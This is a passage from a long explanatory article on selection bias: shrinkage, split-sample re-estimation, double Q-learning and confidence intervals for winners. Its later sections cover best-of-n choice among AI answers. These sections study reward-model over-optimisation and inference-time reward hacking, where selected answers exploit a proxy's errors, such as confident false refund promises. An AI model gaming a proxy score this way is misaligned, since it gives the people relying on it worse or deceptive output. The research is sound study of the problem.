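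Many people find it hard to believe that the number of candidates shouldn't matter. Senn explains in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013) that a fully specified prior contains far more information than the other candidates could add. He drew samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 true values from a normal distribution and tried to recover its shape. The samples of 10 and 100 gave a poor fit, and 1,000 gave only a fair one. Someone who states an exact normal prior is therefore claiming as much knowledge as they would get from seeing thousands of true values, and nine more noisy measurements would hardly add to it. Senn makes the same point about drugs in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), where building a prior from data would require dozens and perhaps thousands of known effects.

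In a hierarchical model, the other candidates' scores again affect the winner's estimate, as they did for the hard letter. In Senn's 2008 example, the highest-scoring compound has a score of 3 and the others average 1. The error variance is 0.5, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the compounds' true activities are independent, the highest scorer's posterior mean is 2.0. But the compounds are chemically related, so the whole class may share part of the prior variance.

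With 100 compounds, the posterior mean is about 1.0 if all the variance is shared, 2.0 if half of it is, and 2.2 if a quarter is. The last figure is above 2.0 because the other scores suggest that the whole class is better than expected, which outweighs the suspicion that the top score was lucky. The right correction therefore depends on how much of the variance is assumed to be shared, and a single set of compounds isn't enough to test that assumption. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, later extended Senn's discussion with an exact formula for the selection bias.

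### What a wrong prior does

The proof of zero disappointment requires the decision maker's prior to match the distribution that the true values come from. In a comment on Senn's 2013 post, Dawid warned that after selection, sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated."

The next table shows how this happens with the drafts. True values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The company knows the average draft's value but may be wrong about how much drafts differ in value. The last three columns give the average overstatement, in points, that remains after shrinkage.

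| Assumed standard deviation of true values | Assumed reliability | Random draft | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.75 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Extremely large | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.25 |

If the prior is right, the number of drafts doesn't matter. If it is wrong, the resulting error averages out for a draft picked at random, but not for the best-scored draft, where it grows with the number of drafts.

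The last row is the same as using raw scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats this as a puzzle, because a very flat prior gives almost the same estimates as no prior, yet the proof implies zero disappointment. The proof applies only if the true values vary as much as the prior assumes, in which case the best candidate is usually so far ahead that errors hardly matter. The post suggests that people's priors tend to be flatter than the real distribution, so some overstatement usually remains.

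None of these mistakes changes which draft the software picks, because all the drafts' scores are equally noisy. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage can improve the choice, but a wrong prior can make it worse. In the earlier example, the precise candidate is the better bet if true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noisy candidate would be better if the standard deviation were more than about 3.3, or if it were still 1 but the mean were above 1.33. A higher mean favors the noisy candidate because its posterior mean depends mostly on the prior mean, and so rises faster with it than the precise candidate's does.

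### Is there a prior for unfamiliar choices?

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls Smith and Winkler's solution "rather straightforward." In one example, charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell hears that a project to reduce existential risks from AI has an astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser concludes that some scepticism is justified and recommends combining the analysis with "an appropriate prior."

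Several readers asked where that prior would come from. One suggested using a rule of thumb instead, that a longer chain of reasoning is more likely to contain a mistake. Another thought the adjusted estimates might hide old mistakes, since they rest on further guesses about value and accuracy. A third pointed out that every option in the post's illustration has the same noise, whereas Karnofsky has to compare modest, well-supported estimates with enormous, uncertain ones.

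A former GiveWell analyst who had led its main cost-effectiveness analyses criticised this way of choosing charities in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Meaningness' *Wrong-way reductions* defines such a reduction as replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder, or even impossible. The objection is that nobody can say how the true values of unprecedented projects are distributed. If so, using Bayes' rule means replacing the question of how much to trust one estimate with a harder question about a whole population of projects.

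This is a serious objection to quoting an exact corrected value for an unfamiliar project. It is a weaker argument for returning to raw estimates, because ranking by them amounts to assuming that true values vary enormously. A decision maker can check which priors would change the choice. In the example of the noisy and precise candidates, someone who is sure that the average is about 0 and the standard deviation is well below 3.3 can prefer the precise one without knowing either figure exactly. If the choice depends on which plausible prior is used, the scores aren't enough to decide, and better measurements would help more than a more elaborate formula.

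### Shrinkage in online experiments

Large online companies are in a better position because they can learn a prior from the thousands of experiments they have already run. In a typical experiment, a random group of users gets a new version of a product and the rest keep the old one.

Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, found that shrinking every result by the same rule could be too severe for the largest effects. Their hybrid method gives each experiment a different prior variance. In the longer 2026 version by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, the estimate is

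estimate = x × v / (v + V), where v = (x² + τ)/4.

Here x is the measured effect, V is its error variance, and τ is the variance of true effects, estimated from past experiments. The prior mean is zero. If V and τ are both 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every result. The hybrid method reduces a result of 0.5 to 0.12, a result of 2 to 1.1, and a result of 6 to only 5.4. Results with equal noise keep the same ranking.

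The researchers tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new groups of users. They compared each estimate with the result of the repeat.

| Method | Average absolute error, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| Raw result | 1.280 |
| Same shrinkage rule for all | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

The hybrid method reduced the error by 21% and the ordinary method by 12%. The repeats also contain errors, which no correction can remove, so the methods' real advantage over raw results is probably larger than these percentages. But the 90% confidence intervals around the raw results had 92% coverage, so selection doesn't seem to have distorted these experiments badly, and they may be only a mild test of a correction for the winner's curse.

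The 2026 paper also tests the methods in simulations. When the prior was right, ordinary shrinkage removed the selection bias, and no other method was expected to beat it. When true effects came from a very heavy-tailed distribution, it did worse than the raw results because it shrank real breakthroughs as if they were luck. It also became less accurate when the true average effect was far from zero, the average the prior assumed. The hybrid method was less accurate than ordinary shrinkage when the prior was right, but held up better when the prior was wrong in these ways.

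The simulations also included what Mudd and colleagues call hidden selection. A company may launch a product only if both clicks and revenue look good, but estimate the effect on revenue alone. If the two effects are correlated, ordinary shrinkage based only on revenue reduces the estimate too much, because the good result for clicks was also evidence that the product worked. The hybrid estimates were less biased here, but their overall squared error was larger.

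The hybrid method corrects extreme results only slightly, which makes sense if the errors are normal, as they nearly are when each experiment averages over many users. A reward model's errors may not be normal, and if they are heavy-tailed, the hybrid method would leave the largest mistakes almost uncorrected.

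## Measuring the winner again on fresh data

Shrinkage requires a prior and some idea of how large the errors are. A company with four drafts and no past records has neither, but it can measure the winner again on fresh data. The first score's error is probably favourable, because the company chose the draft for its high score. The new score played no part in the choice, so its error still averages zero.

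### Why the second score is unbiased

Suppose each candidate has two scores, S₁ and S₂, with independent errors. The chooser picks the candidate with the highest S₁ and uses S₂ to estimate what it is worth. The proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* considers each possible winner in turn:

average of [S₂(chosen) − T(chosen)] = sum over all candidates i of P(i wins) × average of [S₂(i) − T(i)] in the rounds that i wins.

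Whether candidate i wins depends only on the first scores, which are independent of the error in S₂(i). The average error in S₂(i) is therefore the same in the rounds that i wins as in all rounds, and that average is zero if S₂ is unbiased. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the total is too.

The proof holds for any number of candidates, any error distribution and any spread of true values, even if the first score is biased. Draft A, which is worth 6.5 and scored 8.0, would average 6.5 on fresh ratings, although any single rating could be off by a point or more.

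The second score loses this property once it affects the choice. If the company sends the winning draft only when its second rating is at least 7, the second ratings of the letters it sends will be too high on average. The same thing happens if the company rejects a winner whose second rating is low and tries the runner-up.

### What it costs to hold data back

Data reserved for estimating the winner's value can't be used to choose the winner. Suppose the company can afford eight ratings for four drafts. The drafts' true values have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each rating has an independent error with the same standard deviation. If the company gives each draft two ratings and picks the one with the highest average, the winner is on average 0.84 points better than a random draft, but its score is on average 0.42 points too high. If the company chooses using one rating per draft,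 the winner is on average only 0.73 points better than a random draft. But the company can then give the winner the other four ratings, and their average is an unbiased estimate of its value, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5 points.

A firm that splits the data from a finished experiment can't use all of the second half to measure the winner again, because much of that half comes from the losing treatments. Berman and colleagues give a formula for the regret that results from splitting the data when there are two treatments. If the true difference between the treatments is twice the standard deviation of the error in the difference measured on all the data, a firm picks the worse treatment 2.3% of the time when it chooses using all the data and 7.9% of the time when it uses half.

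Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost information. The firm chooses an option using the first half of the data and estimates its value using the second, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two estimates. But the winner may differ between the two rounds, in which case the average doesn't estimate the value of either option.

Both methods estimate the value of a choice made with half the data. If the firm chooses with all its data, it will usually choose better, so the estimate tends to be too low. Bae (2026) measured a large error of this kind in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, a study of AI programs that generate many routes through a set of cities and keep the shortest. Bae asked how much the programs would gain by making more attempts on some maps and fewer on others, with the same total. The gain is the percentage reduction in the routes' excess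 length over a reference route. Each map had a fixed pool of 800 routes, so Bae could calculate the true gain exactly.

| Program | True gain | Same noisy estimates used to choose and to value | One half used to choose, the other to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 1.57% | 2.23% | 0.49% |
| Attention Model | 1.12% | 2.57% | 0.17% |
| Sym-NCO | 1.19% | 2.21% | 0.22% |

Splitting the data understated the gain by a factor of three to seven. In an earlier preprint, Bae took split-sample estimates close to zero as evidence that there was nothing to gain, but Bae retracts that interpretation in the new paper.

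Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations based on experiments from Optimizely, an online testing platform. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the chosen treatment's value, while Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest squared error. Choosing the treatment with the highest score on all the data produced the least regret. A firm can therefore use all its data to choose a treatment and correct only the estimate it reports. When one treatment was much better than the other, the uncorrected score was also the best estimate, because the corrections mostly added noise.

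### Cross-validation and double Q-learning

Machine-learning engineers often test a model by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the results. The model is never tested on the data used to train it, so the average is a reasonable estimate of a single model's performance. But an engineer who compares thirty models this way and reports the best average is using the same test results both to choose the winner and to estimate its performance.

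*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes measuring the winner again on fresh data as the most common procedure, and recommends keeping a separate test set that isn't used to make the choice. In nested cross-validation, the engineer sets aside one part of the data, uses cross-validation on the rest to choose a model, and tests that model on the part set aside. The process is then repeated with each of the other parts set aside in turn. The post reports that the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt studied two versions, one that uses most of the data to choose a model and one that uses most of it to estimate how well the chosen model performs. He found no version that was reliably good, and nested cross-validation sometimes gave estimates that were too low.

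Van Hasselt also applied the idea of two separate estimates to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In the standard method, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation, the program moves its estimate for that action toward

r + γ × (highest Q among the actions now available),

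where γ is a discount for later rewards. The highest Q both picks the next action and values it. If three actions are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest Q averages 0.85, as in Smith and Winkler's example. The program then uses the inflated estimate to update its estimates for earlier situations, so the error can spread.

In double Q-learning, the program keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, which it learns from different data. At each step it randomly selects one of them to update. If it selects Q₁, the new target is

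r + γ × Q₂(the action with the highest Q₁).

The method uses one estimate to pick the action and the other to value it. According to the post, it settled on its final values faster than ordinary Q-learning in van Hasselt's experiments.

But the target is meant to contain the value of the best action, and the program may pick a worse one. Suppose the three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, like Smith and Winkler's options at a separation of 1.0. The highest Q is then, on average, 0.22 above the best action's true value. Double Q-learning's second estimate is unbiased for the chosen action, so it averages 0.68, the mean true value of the actions picked, which is 0.32 below the value of the best action.

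### Confidence intervals that allow for the selection

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) developed corrections that use all the data both to choose the winner and to estimate its value. The corrections require no prior, but they assume normal errors of known size. They also apply to the winner's 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repetitions. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's uncorrected interval contains its true value 95% of the time with two candidates, 90% with four and 78% with ten.

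Their conditional method starts from the fact that draft A won only because its score beat the runner-up's 6.8. Given the other scores, A's winning score comes from a normal distribution cut off below 6.8. The estimate is the true value at which half of such winning scores would be above 8.0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, that value is 7.8. Such estimates are too high as often as they are too low.

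If the runner-up had scored 7.8 instead, the corrected estimate for A would be only 4.7. A score just above the cutoff suggests a low true value but gives little indication of how low, so the interval becomes very long.

| 95% interval for draft A | Runner-up scores 6.8 | Runner-up scores 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0 to 10.0 | 6.0 to 10.0 |
| Conditional | 4.6 to 9.9 | −10.5 to 9.5 |
| Projection | 5.5 to 10.5 | 5.5 to 10.5 |

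The projection interval is wide enough that intervals of this width around all four scores have a 95% chance of each containing its draft's true value, so it works whichever draft wins. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid that uses the conditional method but caps the interval's length at that of a slightly wider projection interval.

Among the rounds that draft A wins, the conditional interval is guaranteed to contain A's true value 95% of the time, and the same is true for every other possible winner. The projection and hybrid intervals have an unconditional guarantee, which means they contain the winner's true value in at least 95% of all rounds but may contain it much less often for a particular winner. If a poor candidate wins only through rare luck, its unconditional interval will nearly always be too high.

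*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) illustrates when each guarantee is appropriate. If a trial picks drug A as the winner, someone assessing how well drug A works needs the conditional guarantee. An unconditional guarantee may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the winning treatment's effectiveness has changed, whichever treatment that is. It may also be enough for the company with the drafts if the company cares about the average letter it sends.

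In a 2021 draft of their paper, Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that offered to match people's charitable donations in several ways. Their corrected estimates for the best offer were below the ordinary confidence interval. They also examined neighbourhoods ranked by the estimated economic prospects of children who grow up there. The corrections lowered the estimates for the top-ranked neighbourhoods, but the evidence that moving to them would help remained strong.

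### When a model chooses and another model checks

The split-sample proof requires the second score to be unbiased for every candidate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how inaccurate a second measurement can be when this isn't true. The paper studies policies that assign each person an option, such as a treatment or a place to live. Historical data show how each person fared under the option they received but not how they would have fared under the others. Researchers therefore often train a model to predict the missing outcomes, use it to find the best policy, and report the improvement it predicts. Some train a second model on separate data to evaluate the policy.

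In one of their examples, a treatment can take any value from 0 to 1, such as the dose of a drug. The benefit rises steadily until the dose reaches 0.9, then drops to zero at 1. Someone who fits a straight line starting at zero will choose the maximum dose and predict 95% of the best possible benefit, but the true benefit is zero. With enough data, a second line fitted to fresh data will be almost identical and give the same wrong prediction. If the peak is closer to 1, the line fits the data better on average, but its prediction for the chosen dose is just as wrong.

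A more flexible model can have a similar problem, because its designers bias it towards simple patterns to keep it from fitting noise. If nearly all refugees in the data went to city B, the data don't show whether education helps people find work everywhere or only in B. The model may attribute half of the benefit to each explanation, and then wrongly predict that less educated refugees would do better elsewhere. A model trained on fresh data of the same kind will tend to make the same mistake.

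Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of refugee resettlement in the United States. They set each simulated refugee's chance of finding a job to the average of one number for the person and another for the location. Every location had a fixed number of places, and all were filled, so no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others to 43 locations, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The kind of model used in a 2018 study of refugee matching predicted a gain of about 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

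Two other kinds of model predicted smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues warn that the models' ranking depends on how the simulation is set up. They also evaluated the assignments with models trained on random resamples of the original data. This reduced the false gain for the kind of model used in the 2018 study, but it was still large.

The simulation shows that this way of evaluating a policy can indicate a large gain when there is none. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that matching refugees to locations fails in reality. After they shared their criticism privately, the 2018 study's researchers produced new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes. Such methods use only the people who were actually sent where the new policy would have sent them, and give more weight to those whose assignments were less likely. They are unbiased if the past assignments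 were random with known probabilities, but with 43 locations few people match, so the estimates are very noisy.

Bastani and colleagues also surveyed papers published in the journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. They found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement, and 53 of these measured the improvement using a model's predictions. In 35 of the 53, the same model chose the policy and evaluated it. Eleven of the 53 (21%) held out data to test the prediction model but still reported the original model's estimate of the policy's improvement. Such a test measures the model's accuracy on past decisions, but the policy may favour the unusual cases where the model is too optimistic. Only four papers trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data, and even this doesn't remove errors that both models share.

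The survey covers one journal and only papers whose abstracts reported an improvement, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. It also doesn't measure how much any reported gain was inflated. When a firm compares a few options and gives everyone the same one, as in an ordinary online experiment, Bastani and colleagues agree that the average results are unbiased and that splitting the data works.

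### Two scoring models trained on the same ratings

Suppose the company picks the draft that one reward model scores highest, then scores it again with a second model trained on the same ratings. The raters couldn't check whether a replacement part had shipped, and they liked letters that confidently said it had. Both models therefore overrate such letters, so if one wins, the second model will probably give it a high score too.

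An error that both models share can change which draft wins if it affects some drafts more than others, unlike an error common to all four. Choosing by the first model's scores favors drafts that the error overrates, and the second model's score includes the same error.

The next table again covers the best of four drafts, with a standard deviation of 1 point for both the true values and each model's errors. The winner's real lead over an average draft is 0.73 points, but its lead in the first model's scores is 1.46.

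| Share of error variance common to both models | Winner's lead according to the second model | Overstatement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1.46 | 0.73 |

If half of the error variance is common to both models, rescoring the winner with the second model removes only half of the overstatement. Rescoring it with a third or fourth model trained on the same ratings wouldn't remove the rest.

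The company might also mistake the shared error for accuracy. When the two models' errors are independent, their scores for the same drafts have a correlation of 0.5, which is the true reliability. When half of the error variance is shared, the correlation rises to 0.75, although neither model is more accurate. If the company used 0.75 to shrink the winner's lead of 1.46 points, it would get 1.09, the same inflated result as the second model's.

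Some of the error the two models share comes from chance, such as a few unusually generous ratings that both learned from. Training each model on a different half of the ratings would make that part independent. But the raters' shared preference for confident letters would appear in both halves. To correct for that, the company needs a measurement that doesn't depend on how a letter reads, such as what the shipping records show or whether the customer had to write again.

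## Choosing the best-scored of a few AI answers

Fresh ratings can show how far a winning letter falls short of its score, but to judge whether the company was right to let a reward model choose its letters, we need to know whether the chosen letters are better than those the AI model would have written in a single attempt. Researchers have measured this for a number of models, though often with far more than four answers to choose from.

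### How best-of-n changes what a model returns

An AI model chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways, some much more likely than others. Best-of-n draws n of these answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. The model is unchanged and could have written any returned answer in a single attempt, so best-of-n changes only how often each answer is returned.

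How much best-of-n changes an answer's probability depends on the answer's rank. Suppose an answer scores higher than a share F of the answers the model gives to this prompt, and no two answers get the same score. Best-of-n returns it only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which makes it n × Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as when the model writes a single answer. With four drafts of a letter, a draft with the highest possible score becomes four times as likely, and a draft with the median score becomes half as likely. Drafts above about the 63rd percentile become more likely, and the rest become less likely. No answer can become more than n times as likely. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this ratio that also covers answers the model writes more than once.

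The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each returned answer, take the natural logarithm of the number of times likelier best-of-n has made it, then average over all returned answers. The average of log F among returned answers is −1/n, so

divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log F) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if every answer has a different score and each answer is very rare. Otherwise it is an upper limit, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. For example, if the AI model always wrote the same letter, best-of-n would change nothing.

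| Answers drawn | Divergence | Square root of the divergence | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 19% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | almost 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | almost 100% |

The divergence measures how much the answers change but not whether they improve. It is the same for a perfect scorer as for one that prefers the worst letters.

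### The gold-model experiments of 2022

To find out whether answers improve, researchers need the true value of a great many of them, and paying people to rate them all is expensive. So in the experiments mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true values. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used nine-tenths of the results to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that pick.

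The average gold score of the chosen answer, measured from that of an unselected answer, followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and it correctly predicted the results.

Under the normal model used for the four drafts, the true gain would be nearly proportional to d, because the average maximum of n normal draws is close to 1.3d for every n from 2 to 1,000. The term −βd² therefore measures how far the proxies' errors depart from that model. This term matters little when d is small but eventually outweighs the first term. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

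The next table shows the formula's results for two imaginary proxies, one whose gain peaks at n = 1,000 and one whose gain peaks at n = 16. Each figure is a share of that proxy's largest gain.

| Gain peaks at | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000 | 55% | 80% | 100% | 91% |
| n = 16 | 83% | 100% | 37% | −78% |

Even the poorer proxy improves the answers when it chooses among four or sixteen, but when it chooses among 60,000 the result is worse than with no selection. A proxy poor enough for its gain to peak at four answers would lose all of that gain by about 34.

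The curve always rises at first if α is positive, so it can't describe a proxy that does harm from the start. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies smaller than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were also hardly better than chance. Above that, more data and larger proxies both gave higher gold scores. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them by less, but the gap between proxy score and gold score stayed almost the same, so the winning scores were no more trustworthy.

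These results may make the proxies look better than they are. The gold model's judgments were always consistent, whereas human raters often disagree, and the gold model had the same GPT-3 design as the proxies.

### Two to eight answers

The clearest result for a choice among a few answers comes from Landesberg's best-of-four test, which used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. Choosing the best-scored answer captured only 21% of the possible gain in true quality, partly because the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly instead of scoring each alone raised the captured share from 21% to 61%. A company with few drafts may gain more from changing how the judge scores them than from generating extra ones.

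*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges on the work of research agents, AI programs that gather and weigh evidence. Each judge scored one verified piece of work alongside four to seven flawed alternatives, and succeeded if it gave the verified work the highest score. Judges succeeded less often than when they compared the verified work with only one alternative.

Some of that drop is unavoidable. In the normal model, a judge that is right in 80% of pairs would pick the one good candidate only 56% of the time against four flawed ones and 45% of the time against seven. Like the worthless drafts set against the standard letter, each added alternative could only make the judge less likely to pick the good one, whereas an extra draft from an AI model may be better than the others. The result shows that judges are less dependable with more candidates, but not that a best-of-8 answer is worse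 than a best-of-2 answer.

### Where accuracy turns down

Several teams that tested larger numbers of answers have seen true quality rise and then fall. Most used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found this pattern with several writing models. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems from three models. As the number of answers (n) grew, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then declined. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that accuracy on the same problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512.

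These three studies aren't independent, because their main results come from the same benchmark and the same family of reward models, called OASST. *From Curiosity to Caution* also tested two small reward models from another family, and accuracy again rose and then fell. The models that wrote the answers were small by 2026 standards, so accuracy may peak at a different number of answers with current systems. In all three studies, accuracy improved as the number of answers first increased, which is the range that matters for a company with four drafts.

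Huang and colleagues explain the pattern with a limit on regret, here the shortfall from some better way of answering the prompt. Apart from constant factors, the limit is

M × C × log(M/ε) / n + √n × ε.

M is the largest possible true value, and ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the writing model's ordinary answers. C is large if the better way of answering relies on answers that the writing model rarely produces. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger draw is more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to n and the typical error by up to √n. Increasing n from 4 to 16 divides the first term by four and doubles the second.

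The second term, which grows as √n, describes a worst case. For four candidates, it allows an error twice the typical size, but if errors are normally distributed, the winner's average error is at most 1.03 times the typical size. For sixteen candidates, the figures are 4 and 1.77. Huang and colleagues prove that √n growth does occur for some reward models whose errors are concentrated in rare answers. They add that it may be impossible to tell in advance at what n the decline begins for a given prompt.

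Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask what shapes the curve of true value against n can take. They list a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline in which any selection does harm. The last possibility matters most for small choices, and there is a simple test for it. Going from one answer to the better-scored of two changes the average true value by

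2 × (covariance of true value and F).

Choosing the higher-scored of two answers to a prompt helps on average if and only if better answers to that prompt tend to score higher. Landesberg's judge ranked answers to the same prompt only slightly better than chance, but that was enough for selection to help.

Khalaf and colleagues claim that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose a model's answers are wrong in the bottom half by score, right from there to the 90th percentile, wrong again up to the 99.9th, and right above that. Accuracy is then 40% for a single answer, 61% at n = 3, about 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000. The claim does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. That may be common, but someone who sees accuracy fall or rise can't be certain that it won't change direction later.

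In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt from a summarisation dataset and deliberately spoiled a proxy for the true reward. The proxy agreed with the true reward except among its highest-scored answers, where higher scores meant worse answers. If the spoiled part is the top 5%, the best-scored of four answers comes from it 19% of the time, and the best-scored of sixteen comes from it 56% of the time. A softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. The researchers also trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels corrupted by noise. Where over-optimisation appeared, true reward again rose before it fell.

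### Selecting less eagerly

One remedy is to choose the top-scored answer only some of the time. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues used, picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ sets how strongly the score counts. With λ = 1 and the scores from the original example, the software would send draft A 73% of the time and draft B 22%.

Huang and colleagues' method never returns an answer that scores below a threshold. It chooses among the rest with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold. The threshold is set so that the average excess over all answers, counting zero for those below, equals β, a setting that determines how cautious the method is. If the four drafts stood for all the answers and β were 1, the threshold would be 5.4. Draft A exceeds it by 2.6 points and draft B by 1.4, so the software would send A 65% of the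 time and B 35%. With β at 0.3 or less, it would always send A. Drawing more answers locates the threshold more precisely but doesn't make the selection stricter, so the method's guarantee holds however many are drawn.

When the scores can be trusted, as in the normal model, this caution reduces the gain because it sometimes means passing over the top-scored draft.

*From Curiosity to Caution* keeps the strict choice but changes the scores. Its method, pessimistic selection, marks down answers that look unfamiliar, since a reward model is most likely to be wrong about texts unlike those it learned from. The researchers train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal signals on ordinary answers. On an ordinary answer the prediction is accurate, and on a strange one it tends to miss. The software then ranks answers by

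score − λ × (prediction error).

If draft A had a prediction error of 2 and draft B one of 0.5, then with λ = 1 their scores would fall to 6.0 and 6.3, and B would win.

The results below are percentages of correct answers. The researchers trained the smaller network only on GSM8K, so they used MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard to test whether it also works on other kinds of problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers a wide range of reasoning tasks.

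| Problems | Rule for choosing | Highest at any n | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Score alone | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| | Score with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Score alone | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| | Score with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Score alone | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| | Score with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

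On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy a little and removed most of the later decline, though accuracy still fell somewhat from its peak under every rule. On the other two sets, the software did best when it returned the most ordinary-looking answer without using the reward model's scores. The scores apparently did more harm than good there, so these results are as much a reason to doubt the scores as to favor the penalty. Each peak accuracy is the highest of several noisy results and is therefore probably slightly too high, but that can't explain a fall of nearly eight points.

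A company can also use its records to decide how many answers, n, to draw. Khalaf and colleagues' method requires the true value of every sampled answer, while Schweisthal and colleagues need only one observed result per prompt. They estimate how well each possible n would have done and choose the one with the largest lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single answer. If none of those bounds is above zero, the company draws only one answer. The bounds account for the optimizer's curse that arises from choosing n by comparing noisy estimates.

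### A rare flaw that always wins

Even if quality usually rises over the first few answers, choosing among four can be unsafe, because an average can hide rare failures. Suppose one drafted letter in 1,000 promises a refund that the company doesn't owe, and the reward model always gives such letters the top score because readers like them. The software then sends a flawed letter whenever at least one of the n drafts has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

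| Drafts per letter | Letters sent with the flaw | Flawed letters among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 4 | 0.40% | 399 |
| 16 | 1.59% | 1,588 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 63,230 |

For one customer, the risk is still small with four or even sixteen drafts. Over many letters, though, the company sends almost four times as many false promises with four drafts as it would without selection, and almost sixteen times as many with sixteen, which is close to the largest increase that best-of-n can cause. A manager who read 50 letters, each chosen from four drafts, would have an 82% chance of seeing no flaw. The low divergence at n = 4 does not prevent this increase. Wahi argues more generally that a small shift can still concentrate on an error close to the model's ordinary behaviour, and that finding a rare error depends on its frequency and the number of draws.

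Best-of-n selection makes errors more common when they raise the reward model's score, but rarer when they lower it. If drafts with false promises always got the lowest scores, the software would send one only when all four drafts contained a false promise, which would happen once in a trillion letters.

Whether this makes selection a bad choice depends on how much harm a flawed letter does. With a reliability of one half, choosing among four drafts gains 0.73 points per letter but makes the flaw more frequent by 0.3 percentage points. The harm cancels the gain only if a flawed letter is about 240 points worse than an ordinary one. Going from four drafts to sixteen adds another 0.52 points and another 1.2 percentage points of flawed letters, so the extra drafts do more harm than good if a flawed letter is more than about 44 points worse. A difference that large is impossible on a scale from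 0 to 10, but a letter that leads to a lawsuit could easily do that much harm, and an average quality rating would hardly reflect it.

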